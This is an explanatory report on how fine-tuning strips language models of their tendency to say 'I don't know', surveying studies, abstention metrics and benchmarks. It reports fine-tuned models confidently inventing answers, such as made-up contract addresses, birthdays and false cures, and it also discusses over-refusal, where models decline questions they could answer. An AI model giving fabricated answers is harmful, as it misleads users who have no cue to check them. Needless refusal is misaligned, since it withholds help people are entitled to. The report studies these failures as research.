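# How fine-tuning makes language models stop admitting ignorance, and how this leads to hallucination

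## What it means for a language model to admit ignorance

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, from the text so far. Companies that release such models for general use also train them to reply "I don't know" when a question is beyond their knowledge, which researchers call abstention. Fine-tuning, a further round of training, can remove this behavior even when the new training material has nothing to do with admitting ignorance. The model then tends to hallucinate, which means giving a fluent, confident answer that is false or has no basis.

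In *Don't Make It Up*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama3-8B-Instruct whose death Cardinal Kevin Farrell had announced on 21 April 2025. The answer was Pope Francis, but Meta had released this small model in 2024, so its training data could not have covered the event. The model replied that it had no information. The researchers then fine-tuned it on PISTOL, a collection of questions and answers about contracts between invented companies. Fine-tuned versions of the model answered the same question with "Ringo Starr's" or "a 14-year-old boy".

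In the Farrell case, fine-tuning made the model stop admitting ignorance when it could not answer a question. The model did not forget who had died, because it had never learned this. Factual forgetting is a separate failure, in which fine-tuning makes a model lose an answer it used to give correctly, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*.

### Where abstention comes from

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, they adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output (about eight billion in Llama3-8B), so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next in a very large body of text. The resulting model works much like autocomplete. The training text ends at a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff.

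A pre-trained language model has no built-in reason to stop where its knowledge ends. Sentences that begin "Adam Kalai was born on" continue with a date, so a model trained on such sentences supplies one too. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. DeepSeek-V3 had received further training after pre-training, so the tendency to supply an answer can persist beyond that first stage.

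The same paper derives a lower limit on these errors. It uses the language model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate. If a birthday never appeared in the training data, no pattern distinguishes the true date from the 364 false ones. The classifier can then do little better than guessing at random, and the date the model generates is almost always wrong. This leads to an estimate for arbitrary facts in general. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often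 things occur in the data, and pre-training pushes models towards calibration.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lower limit on hallucination holds even if the training text contains plenty of "I don't know" and no falsehoods. Intuitively, when someone writes that they don't know a person's birthday, the sentence reflects a gap in the writer's knowledge and contains no information about which facts the model will fail to retain.

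Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. The result rules out only a model that both fits the text well and makes no errors. A later training stage can therefore teach a model to abstain by moving it away from pure imitation of text.

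That later stage is alignment training. It usually combines supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts, with training on human judgements of which answers are better. To teach abstention this way, developers need questions that this particular model cannot answer, and they find them by testing it. Meta's developers describe such a procedure for the Llama 3 family in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024):

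1. Take a passage from the pre-training data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage.
3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 grade the answers for correctness, with the passage as the reference.
5. Have it also grade how informative the answers are.
6. Where the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal, which then serves as training data.

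The fourth and fifth steps together pick out confident invention. A vague reply that commits to nothing would not qualify.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, use a similar test. One of their variants accounts for partial knowledge by training the model to abstain in proportion to how often its answers are wrong. They sample ten answers to a question, such as who the dwarf is among the main characters of *The Lord of the Rings*. If three answers correctly give Gimli and seven are wrong, they add three copies of the question with the right answer to the training set, and seven with an apology for not being able to answer.

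Measurements suggest that models learn to abstain largely at this stage, though unevenly. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared a pre-trained Llama 3.1 model with published copies of Tülu 3, a version of the same model, from each stage of its further training. The later copies abstained more often where they should on most kinds of question, but improved little on questions whose context lacks a necessary detail. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer aligned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that they leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, with a range from 11% to 41%. Fine-tuning therefore starts from models that already lean towards answering some questions they should decline.

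### Why people fine-tune an aligned model

Organisations that adopt a released model often want it to handle material the developer never had, such as their own contracts and customer records, or events after the knowledge cutoff. Shen and colleagues name finance, law and healthcare as fields where demand for training on private data is growing. Other organisations want better performance in a specialist field such as medicine. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses medical question answering as one of its tasks for studying the side effects of fine-tuning.

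In this report, "starting model" means the aligned model before such fine-tuning. Many papers call it the "base model", which is confusing because elsewhere that term means a model that has only been pre-trained.

The further training takes one of two general forms. Supervised training again gives the model answers to reproduce, as in the PISTOL example. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule or another model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In both cases, the developer also chooses which parameters to change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices alongside them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA at rank 8 (the setting in Shen and colleagues' experiments) adds the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096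 matrix. The developer then trains 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million.

Developers who want to limit side effects often add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For two distributions P and Q over the same possible outputs, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over every output x. It equals zero when the two agree everywhere, and it grows when Q gives little probability to outputs that P favours. Suppose that on some question the starting model abstains with probability 90% and answers with probability 10%. If fine-tuning shifts these figures to 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.04. If fine-tuning reverses them, it is about 1.76. Adding this number, multiplied by some weight, to the quantity that training minimises makes large departures from the old behaviour expensive. The penalty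 acts directly only on the prompts for which the developer computes it, so the choice of prompts matters a great deal.

Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve a model's tendency to abstain. Shen and colleagues found that in some settings, fine-tuned models abstained on fewer than one in twenty of the questions that called for it.

### Abstention and harm refusal

A model may begin with something like "I apologize, but I can't" both when it declines to explain how to hack voting machines and when it declines to say whose death Kevin Farrell announced. The voting-machine request, a test prompt in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, leads to harm refusal, in which the model may well have relevant information but declines because giving it would be dangerous. The Farrell case is an example of abstention. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish abstention from harm refusal by whether the model has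 enough information to answer.

Yang and colleagues point out that a list of questions on which one model should abstain may be wrong for another, because models differ in what they know. A developer can still use one set of harmful prompts on any model, since people decide which requests are harmful. Both refusal and abstention can go too far. The Llama 3 developers use the term "false refusal" for cases where a model turns down a harmless request, such as how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. The equivalent error in abstention is over-refusal, where the model says it does not know although it could have answered correctly.

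Many papers use "refusal" both for declining harmful requests and for abstaining when the model does not know the answer. A finding that fine-tuning weakens one of these behaviours does not by itself show that it weakens the other.

### Unknown and unanswerable questions

The Farrell question has an answer, and a model with more recent training data could give it. Questions like this, which have an answer the model never learned, are called unknown questions. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking who wrote the paper "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know". A model without honesty training replies "Jacob Devlin et al. in 2019", but the first author was Saurav Kadavath and the paper dates from 2022.

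Other questions cannot be answered as asked. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned and which medical knowledge cannot supply. A question can also be unanswerable because it rests on a false premise or because nobody knows the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore define abstention broadly, counting a reply that asks for the missing weight or points out the false premise as well as a plain "I don't know".

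To abstain on an unknown question, a model needs some indication of the limits of its own training. The wording of an unanswerable question often shows that it has no answer. For example, one test question in Shen and colleagues' experiments asks about a creature from a place called "RYFUNOP". A model may therefore abstain reliably on unanswerable questions and still invent answers to unknown ones, and a test made up only of obvious nonsense would not detect this failure.

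### Self-knowledge and self-expression

Yang and colleagues measure whether a model "knows" the answer to a question by counting how often its sampled answers are correct. Shi and colleagues divide a model's honesty about its knowledge into self-knowledge, an internal signal that separates what the model knows from what it does not, and self-expression, which means faithfully conveying that signal in the output.

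DeepSeek-V3's answers about a birthday show how a model's output can differ from its internal state. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests that no date stood out internally as the answer. Yet each reply gave a specific day and month without expressing doubt, even though the prompt had invited the model to hold back. "I don't know" would have reflected its internal state more faithfully.

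Fine-tuning could damage either a model's internal signal of whether it knows an answer or its ability to express that signal, called self-expression. Shi and colleagues argue that it mostly harms self-expression, based on results from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations (the vectors of numbers it computes while processing a text). If the signal survives, a developer only has to reconnect it to the output, but if it is lost, the model would have to learn it again.

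### Why a false answer costs more than an admission

A user who reads "I don't know" can look elsewhere, but a specific, fluent answer usually gives them no cue to do so. The harm from a made-up answer depends on how it is used. Kalai and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less damage than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, and Shi and colleagues mention models that recommend false cures.

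A simple scoring rule can determine when a model should answer and when it should abstain. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, which is not an extreme penalty for an error about a drug dose, the threshold rises to 90%. A model should not always abstain, since it would then earn nothing on the questions it can answer.

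Fine-tuning on private records makes wrong answers especially hard to catch. In Shen and colleagues' study, the fine-tuned model reproduced its training contracts almost perfectly, including their made-up addresses, which looked like "941 Tncnje Way". When the researchers asked for the delivery address in a contract outside the training data, the starting model replied that it had no access to private documents, but the fully fine-tuned model answered "953 Aupudl Street". An employee who had already checked several of the system's correct answers would have no reason to doubt that address.

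## How the loss of abstention is measured

Researchers test whether fine-tuning has weakened abstention by asking the starting model and the fine-tuned model the same questions and comparing their replies. They need the comparison because the starting model may already have been inventing answers to them.

The prompt must also be the same before and after fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter chat model from Meta's Llama 2 family on trivia answers, using a prompt that said the model could decline if it did not know. Tested with that prompt, the starting model abstained on about 34% of the questions it could not answer, and the fine-tuned model never abstained. With only the question as a prompt, the starting model also never abstained, so comparing that result with the fine-tuned model's would hide the loss. The question format also matters. On multiple-choice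 questions, the starting model abstained on under 2% of those it could not answer, even with the prompt that allowed it to decline, so fine-tuning had almost no abstention to remove.

Researchers also include answerable questions, because otherwise a model that says "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect score. *SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of *Don't Make It Up*, also checks how well the fine-tuned model reproduces its new material, using ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a reply shares with the expected answer. A method that barely changed the model would easily preserve abstention, so a good abstention score means little unless the model has also learned the new material.

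### Refusal rate, refusal gap and F1

The refusal rate is the share of questions on which a model abstains ("refusal" here means abstention, not harm refusal). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, compute it separately for unanswerable and answerable questions and take the difference:

refusal gap = refusal rate on unanswerable questions − refusal rate on answerable questions.

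A large gap between the refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions means the model abstains selectively. In tests of 2023 models, Mistral-7B-Instruct refused 53.8% of the unanswerable questions, slightly more than GPT-3.5 at 51.7%. But it also refused 17.5% of the answerable ones, twice as many as GPT-3.5, so its gap was smaller (36 percentage points, compared with 43).

Shi and colleagues report the refusal gap together with F1, which treats abstention as a way of detecting unanswerable questions. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, with recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains:

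F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions. The table compares a starting model, a fine-tuned model that has mostly stopped abstaining, and a model that refuses every question.

| | Abstentions on unanswerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions | Refusal gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90 | 10 | 80 points | 0.90 |
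| Fine-tuned model | 5 | 1 | 4 points | 0.09 |
| Model that refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 points | 0.67 |

Five of the fine-tuned model's six abstentions are appropriate, so its precision is still 0.83, but its recall has fallen to 0.05, which lowers its F1 to about 0.09. The model that refuses everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is about 0.67 even though it does not distinguish between the two kinds of question.

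This flaw shows up in real data. Rehearsal, one of the methods Shi and colleagues tested, mixes a small number of "I don't know" examples into the fine-tuning data. On FalseQA, which has 2,365 questions with false premises and 2,365 without, a model trained this way had an F1 of 67.05%, compared with 56.51% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its refusal gap was only 2.28 points, compared with 23.34. A model that refused every question would have an F1 of 66.67%. Because FalseQA has equal numbers of both kinds of question, we can calculate each model's refusal rates from its F1 and refusal gap. The Rehearsal model must have refused about 99% of the unanswerable questions and 97% of the answerable ones, and the ordinary fine-tuned model about 50% and 26%. Rehearsal therefore raised F1 by making the model refuse nearly every question. Shi and colleagues left it out of a later comparison because of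 its poor refusal gap.

F1 also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If that share is s, a model that refuses every question has an F1 of 2s/(1 + s), which is 67% when half the questions are unanswerable and 46% when three in ten are. An F1 of 50% would therefore be worse than refusing everything in the first case but better in the second. On another test set, SelfAware, the Rehearsal model had an F1 of 48.51% and a gap of 6.25 points. Near-total refusal would produce these figures if about three in ten of the questions were unanswerable.

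The refusal gap has its own weakness, since it doesn't show how often a model refuses overall. A model with refusal rates of 5% and 1% has the same four-point gap as one with rates of 99% and 95%, though the first invents answers to nearly everything and the second answers almost nothing. Publishing both refusal rates would avoid this problem and the one with F1.

### Scores based on what the model knew before

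A particular model may not be able to answer every answerable question. On one set of answerable questions in Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 was right 54% of the time and Mistral-7B-Instruct 35%. If Mistral abstains on a question it would have got wrong, the refusal gap counts this as a mistake, even though it was right to abstain.

Yang and colleagues get around this by using the model's own earlier answers to decide what it knows. They classify each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention, both before and after training. This gives nine possible combinations for each question:

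| Before training | Correct after | Wrong after | Abstains after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | still correct | factual forgetting | over-refusal |
| Wrong | newly correct | still wrong | abstention gained |
| Abstains | newly correct | abstention lost | abstention kept |

They define three scores from the number of questions in each cell:

prudence = (abstention gained + abstention kept) / (still wrong + abstention lost + abstention gained + abstention kept)

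over-conservativeness = over-refusal / (still correct + factual forgetting + over-refusal)

honesty = ½ · (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness).

Prudence measures how often a model abstains when it has no correct answer to give. Over-conservativeness measures how often, after training, it abstains on questions it used to get right. Yang and colleagues designed these scores for training that teaches a model to abstain, but they work equally well for training that makes a model stop abstaining.

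For example, suppose the starting model in the earlier table answered 90 of the 100 answerable questions correctly and gave 10 wrong answers to unanswerable ones. Yang and colleagues score a starting model by comparing it with itself, which here gives a prudence of 100/110, or 91%, and an honesty score of about 95%. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the model abstains on one question it used to get right, still answers the other 89 correctly, and gives wrong answers to the ten answerable questions on which it used to abstain. Its prudence is now 5/110, or about 5%, its over-conservativeness is 1/90, or about 1%, and its honesty score is 52%.

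An honesty score of 52% means that nearly all of the original behavior is gone, because a model that never abstains scores 50%, as does one that always abstains. The starting model is compared with itself, so its over-conservativeness is zero by construction, and its score does not reflect any over-refusal that was there before fine-tuning.

The table of combinations is more informative than the scores because it gives separate counts for lost abstentions and factual forgetting. Yang and colleagues do not score forgetting because they regard it as a loss of ability rather than a form of dishonesty. A refusal rate cannot distinguish the two failures because it does not measure whether the model could ever answer correctly.

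### Recognising an abstention

All of these measures require a person or program to decide whether a reply counts as an abstention. Researchers have used several methods, and the results can differ considerably.

*Don't Make It Up* measured abstention by embedding similarity. An embedding is a vector that represents the meaning of a text, and the score reflects how close a reply's embedding is to that of a typical admission of ignorance. Good abstentions vary in wording, so the practical ceiling is about 0.65. A score of 0.6 therefore means that abstention is nearly intact, not that the model abstained 60% of the time.

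String matching is simpler. Yang and colleagues search each reply for six phrases, including "i apologize", "not aware of" and "i'm not able to". Liu and colleagues also use keywords, and their results agreed closely with human judgement on their data. *SEAT* uses both string matching and 20 human judges, who accepted a reply only if the model clearly admitted a lack of knowledge and referred to the content of the question, so a bare "I don't know" did not count.

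The next table shows some of the *SEAT* scores, as the share of replies each scoring method counted as abstentions. SEAT is also the fine-tuning method the paper proposes for preserving abstention. CLoRA is a variant of LoRA that limits changes to the model's outputs.

| Fine-tuning method | Model and training data | String matching | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT | Llama3-8B, invented contracts | 0.835 | 0.954 |
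| LoRA | Llama3-8B, invented authors | 0.215 | 0.127 |
| CLoRA | Llama3-8B, invented authors | 0.068 | 0.162 |
| CLoRA | Qwen2.5-7B, recent news | 0.089 | 0.267 |
| Full fine-tuning | both models, all three datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 |

String matching can miss valid abstentions. When the researchers asked for a unit price in a contract outside the training data, one model replied that it would need "specific details from the contract", a reasonable abstention that contains none of the usual phrases. String matching can also overcount, because a reply may contain a listed phrase and then speculate, or may be too generic for the human judges to accept. On the invented authors, LoRA scores well above CLoRA by string matching but slightly below it according to the human judges. The collapse under full fine-tuning appears with either measure, but small differences between training methods may depend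 on the measure used.

Human judgement is not a perfect standard either. Shen and colleagues give a second example of an abstention that string matching missed, in which the question is who decides the shipping method in a contract. The model's reply describes how companies usually settle such matters and never says that it has not seen the contract. The judges counted this as an abstention, but arguably should have rejected it, because their written instructions rule out vague hedging.

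Many newer tests use another language model as the judge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge, uses a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with manual grading better than the other models the researchers tried. It labels each reply correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. A model judge can handle unusual wording, but someone still has to write the rules. In one example from the judge's instructions, a model is asked who first proposed a certain thought experiment. It replies that it is not aware of who it was, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet (it was Ginet). *AA-Omniscience* counts this as not attempted. The instructions for *SEAT*'s human judges treat partial guesses as failures, so the same reply would probably score zero there.

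Researchers disagree more seriously about how to count replies that deny the premise of a question. *AbstentionBench* counts pointing out a false premise as abstention, and Liu and colleagues treat it as the desired behavior on FalseQA. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models about recent additions to the video game *Minecraft*. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would give no protection. The item exists and gives four armor points. The model had no grounds for ruling it out, so Thakur and colleagues count such replies separately from abstentions. They repeated their analysis with a lenient rule that accepts premise denials as abstentions. Their results on retrieving documents held up, but those on step-by-step reasoning and on model release dates changed. The model they used as a judge had agreed with the human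 majority on 96% of 70 sample replies, so in this case the definition of abstention mattered more than the judge's errors.

### Question sets and the cues they contain

Liu and colleagues compiled UnknownBench from three sets of questions, each with an answerable control group of about the same size:

- FalseQA, which an earlier group of researchers created, pairs questions such as "Name a reason why human blood is colorless?" with versions whose premise is true.
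- NEC (non-existent concepts) has 2,078 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Eprurg", and 2,072 about real ones.
- RefuNQ takes real search questions and replaces a noun with an invented word. "What is the orange stuff on my sushi?" becomes a question about "my Wazzasoft". It has 2,173 altered questions and 2,266 originals.

Shi and colleagues use all three, together with SelfAware and Known-Unknown Questions, two sets from 2023 that contain questions nobody can answer. Yang and colleagues consider these questions relatively easy for models to identify, and wrote 1,000 harder ones, each asking who wrote a scientific paper published in 2023. The titles are easy to confuse with others, and nothing in the question shows that the paper is recent.

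Researchers also need fine-tuning material that they can be sure the starting model has never seen, and one solution is to make it up. TOFU consists of 200 fictional authors with 20 questions about each, and the PISTOL sample that Shen and colleagues use has 20 questions about each of 20 invented contracts. A researcher can fine-tune a model on one of these sets and test whether it still abstains on the other. Shen and colleagues also built a set by having GPT-4o write questions about Wikinews reports from January to June 2025, after the knowledge cutoffs of the models they tested.

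Their main abstention test is easier than any of these. It has 187 questions about invented concepts, including one about the rules of "the imaginary sport ftszeqohwq", where the word "imaginary" is a cue to abstain. When Shen and colleagues trained models on PISTOL and tested them on TOFU, or the other way round, every method they compared with SEAT did worse than on the 187 questions. Results from questions with such obvious cues therefore probably understate the damage to abstention.

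More realistic material can contain cues too. Llama3-8B declined one PISTOL question partly because the company names, "Kbyymf SA" and "Fcgqkv Ltd", looked randomly generated. A real company's contract would not contain such names. News questions involve real people and places, but they often include a date, and a model may abstain only because the date is later than its training data. They also become less useful as a test over time, because models with later cutoffs may know the answers.

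Thakur and colleagues tried to remove these cues. They wrote 300 unanswerable questions from *Minecraft* wiki pages created after 31 March 2025 and 700 answerable questions from older pages, using the same procedure for both. They dropped any question that mentioned a month or year, or contained a word such as "new" or "recently". They tried three models as question writers and chose the one whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hardest to tell apart by wording. They also asked the models the unanswerable questions without any documents, to check whether the models already knew the answers. Researchers can repeat the procedure with a later cutoff for newer models. Because the subject matter isn't invented for the test, these questions are closer to what a company's fine-tuned model would face than questions about imaginary sports.

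### What public scores can and cannot show

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, regularly publishes scores on AA-Omniscience that separate wrong answers from abstentions. In the original version, Jackson and colleagues used 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Their prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. If a model gives c correct, p partly correct and i incorrect answers and abstains a times, its scores are:

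index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

This hallucination rate is narrower than the usual meaning of the term. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right, which also include those it abstained on or answered partly. A model with 80% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 50% is therefore wrong on 10% of all questions. In the index, a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a correct one adds, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that abstained on every question would score 0. In November 2025 this would have put it fourth out of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, of which the best scored 4.8.

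Scores have since risen a great deal. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, which includes models released up to November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the updated test, at 79%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which is far smaller than the leading models, is next at 8%. In an earlier edition of *All evaluations*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 44, while MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model can achieve such a low rate by abstaining on almost every question, so the rate is a poor measure of what it knows.

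These scores cover only finished models, not the models they were fine-tuned from. If a model has a high hallucination rate, later fine-tuning may have made it stop abstaining, or its developer may never have trained it to abstain.

Even comparing a model's index before and after fine-tuning could mislead. Suppose a model initially answers 30% of the questions correctly and 14% wrongly, and abstains on 56%, giving it an index of 16. Fine-tuning teaches it many new facts but also stops it from abstaining, so it now answers 60% correctly and 40% wrongly. Its index rises to 20, even though its share of wrong answers has almost tripled. The hallucination rate would reveal the change by rising from 20% to 100%, but it would not show which new errors replaced abstentions and which replaced correct answers. Jackson and colleagues have released 600 of their questions, so a developer could ask a model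 these before and after fine-tuning and count how many replies changed from an abstention to a wrong answer.

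## How supervised fine-tuning suppresses "I don't know"

Supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred new facts can completely stop a model from admitting ignorance. Shen and colleagues showed this with two aligned models, Meta's Llama3-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model on one of three sets of questions and answers: PISTOL's invented contracts (400 pairs), TOFU's invented authors (4,000 pairs) or news from 2025. They continued training until the models had memorised the material. After full fine-tuning, the models' answers to the training questions about contracts and authors contained every word of the expected answers. The researchers then asked each model the 187 questions about invented concepts, and human judges decided which replies properly admitted ignorance.

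The judges accepted none of the fully fine-tuned models' replies and between 0% and 15.2% of the LoRA models' replies. The LoRA models abstained slightly more often after training on TOFU than on PISTOL or the news, where the rate stayed below 5%. LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, but this did little to preserve abstention.

Shen and colleagues publish no scores for the starting models. They report only, in an appendix, that they checked beforehand that the models admitted not knowing the answers to such questions. The exact size of the drop is unknown, but it was probably large, because the Llama model trained with SEAT scored up to 0.954 with the same judges and the starting model is unlikely to have scored much lower.

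After training on PISTOL, the Llama model gave short answers in place of admissions of ignorance. Asked when Jaime Vasquez, an invented author from TOFU, recognised his inclination towards writing, the starting model replied that it could not find any information on a person of that name. The fully fine-tuned model answered "16" and the LoRA version "1983". Asked about the warranty period in a contract outside its training data, the fully fine-tuned model answered "5". PISTOL's own answers are similarly short, such as "10" for the length of a cooling-off period in days.

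### Why another study found a smaller loss

Shi and colleagues found that models kept much more of their tendency to abstain. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, once on HotpotQA (general-knowledge questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia) and once on MedMCQA (medical questions). The table gives the refusal gap after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Test set | Why the questions have no answer | Gap after HotpotQA | Gap after MedMCQA |
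|---|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | nobody knows | 51 | 46 |
| Known-Unknown Questions | nobody knows | 50 | 48 |
| FalseQA | false premise | 23 | 29 |
| RefuNQ | invented word in a real search question | 17 | 30 |
| NEC | invented thing | 14 | 21 |

The refusal rates on NEC and RefuNQ can be calculated from the gap and the F1 score, as for FalseQA. After training on HotpotQA, the model abstained on about 24% of the unanswerable questions in NEC and 20% of those in RefuNQ. After training on MedMCQA, it abstained on about 33% and 39%. On SelfAware, both versions still abstained on roughly half of the unanswerable questions, assuming that 30% of all the questions are unanswerable.

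The contrast with Shen and colleagues' results comes partly from the choice of test questions. Their 187 questions are about invented creatures and sports. The closest match among Shi and colleagues' tests is NEC, where the HotpotQA model had its smallest gap. On this kind of question, the abstention rates to compare are about 24% and 0% to 15%. Shen and colleagues did not test their models on questions that nobody can answer, such as those in SelfAware, where the models might have done better.

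The two studies may also differ in how thoroughly the models memorised their training material. Shen and colleagues trained for near-perfect recall. Shi and colleagues report that their models answered 31% of HotpotQA's test questions and 10% of MedMCQA's correctly, but the models had not trained on those questions, so the figures do not measure how well they memorised the training questions.

Another possible explanation is how much of the material was new. The invented contracts and authors were entirely new to the starting models, whereas many HotpotQA answers probably weren't, because they come from Wikipedia, which is used in pre-training. But fine-tuning on real facts can also suppress abstention. Yang and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model stopped abstaining altogether after fine-tuning on ordinary trivia.

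Answer format seems less likely to be the main cause. PISTOL's answers are very short, which leaves no room for hedging, but HotpotQA's answers are also short. Format could still have some effect, because the LoRA models abstained slightly more often after training on TOFU, whose answers are full sentences, than after training on PISTOL. However, the two datasets also differ in size and subject.

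Neither study changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so these explanations remain untested. Shi and colleagues plot their starting model's honesty falling substantially during fine-tuning, but they do not tabulate its scores. The 14-point gap on NEC could therefore reflect a large loss during fine-tuning or a starting model that was already weak on invented concepts.

### What the training loss leaves out

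Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a number called the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt x and a given answer made up of tokens (words or word fragments) y₁ to y_L, the loss is

loss = −Σ log π(y_l | x, y₁, …, y_{l−1}),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer, and π is the probability the model gives to each token after the prompt and the correct preceding tokens. If the model gives the first token of the answer a probability of 0.95, that token adds about 0.05 to the loss. If it gives it a probability of 0.001, the token adds about 6.9.

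This formula has no term for whether the model had learned the answer. Suppose the prompt asks for an address in a contract the model has never seen, and the given answer is "941 Tncnje Way". The honest response would be an apology, but the loss treats probability on an apology the same as probability on a wrong address, since neither goes to "941". The model also never generates its own answers during this training, so the loss never penalizes it for making one up.

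The loss pushes hardest against abstention on the questions where the model abstains most. Before a model outputs probabilities, it computes a score, called a logit, for each possible token. One training step raises the logit of the training example's next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives that token. It lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's probability.

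Suppose the model gives "I", the start of "I apologize", a probability of 0.9 on the contract question. The training step then pushes the logit of "I" down with a strength of 0.9. On a question the model can reliably answer, the probability of "I" might be only 0.02, which makes the push 45 times weaker. Fine-tuning on invented facts is therefore close to a worst case, because the starting model would decline almost every question in the training set.

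Training's push against apologies weakens as they become less likely, but it does not reverse, because no training answer contains one. A model that has memorised every answer must give almost no probability to an apology on any training question. This does not yet explain why the model would also stop apologising on questions outside the training set.

### How a shift in one token can remove abstention

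The first token of a reply often settles whether the model abstains. A reply that begins with "941" has already committed to an address, while one that begins with "I" may well continue with "apologize". The odds between the two openings depend on the difference between their logits:

odds of refusing = e^(logit of the refusal token − logit of the answer token).

The next table uses made-up numbers for illustration. It assumes that fine-tuning lowers this difference by 5 on every question, including those outside the training set, and leaves out all other openings.

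| Odds of refusing before | Probability before | Odds of refusing after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 0.67 to 1 | 40% |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 0.06 to 1 | 6% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.007 to 1 | 0.7% |

A model that refused nine times out of ten would now refuse about once in eighteen attempts. A starting model that was more likely to refuse would still refuse more often after the same shift. This might explain Shi and colleagues' results, if their starting model was more likely to refuse questions that nobody can answer than questions about invented things. Checking this would require the starting model's scores.

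The illustration also shows that a fine-tuned model can have an abstention rate of zero and still have some tendency to abstain. Many tests have the model output its most probable token at every step. On the question in the top row, such a test would record an abstention before fine-tuning and an invented answer afterwards, even though the model still gives the refusal a probability of 40%.

The important assumption is that the shift applies to all questions alike. Fine-tuning could instead change the odds only on the training questions, so that the model learns the contracts but still abstains elsewhere. Shen and colleagues' results rule this out for the models they trained, but the loss formula doesn't explain why the shift spreads to other questions.

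### The behavior-cloning hypothesis

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed an explanation in a 2023 talk, which the technology site The Decoder summarised. In his account, a pre-trained model holds a graph of facts, and fine-tuning teaches it a function that looks up facts in the graph and turns them into words.

Suppose the fine-tuning data include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model has already stored this fact, the example trains it to output facts it has stored. Suppose the data also include a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model has never encountered the answer, "Solo". Because the model cannot look the answer up, the example trains it to guess, even though the answer in the data is true. Schulman calls this kind of training behavior cloning, because the model copies the behavior of whoever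 wrote the answers without having their knowledge.

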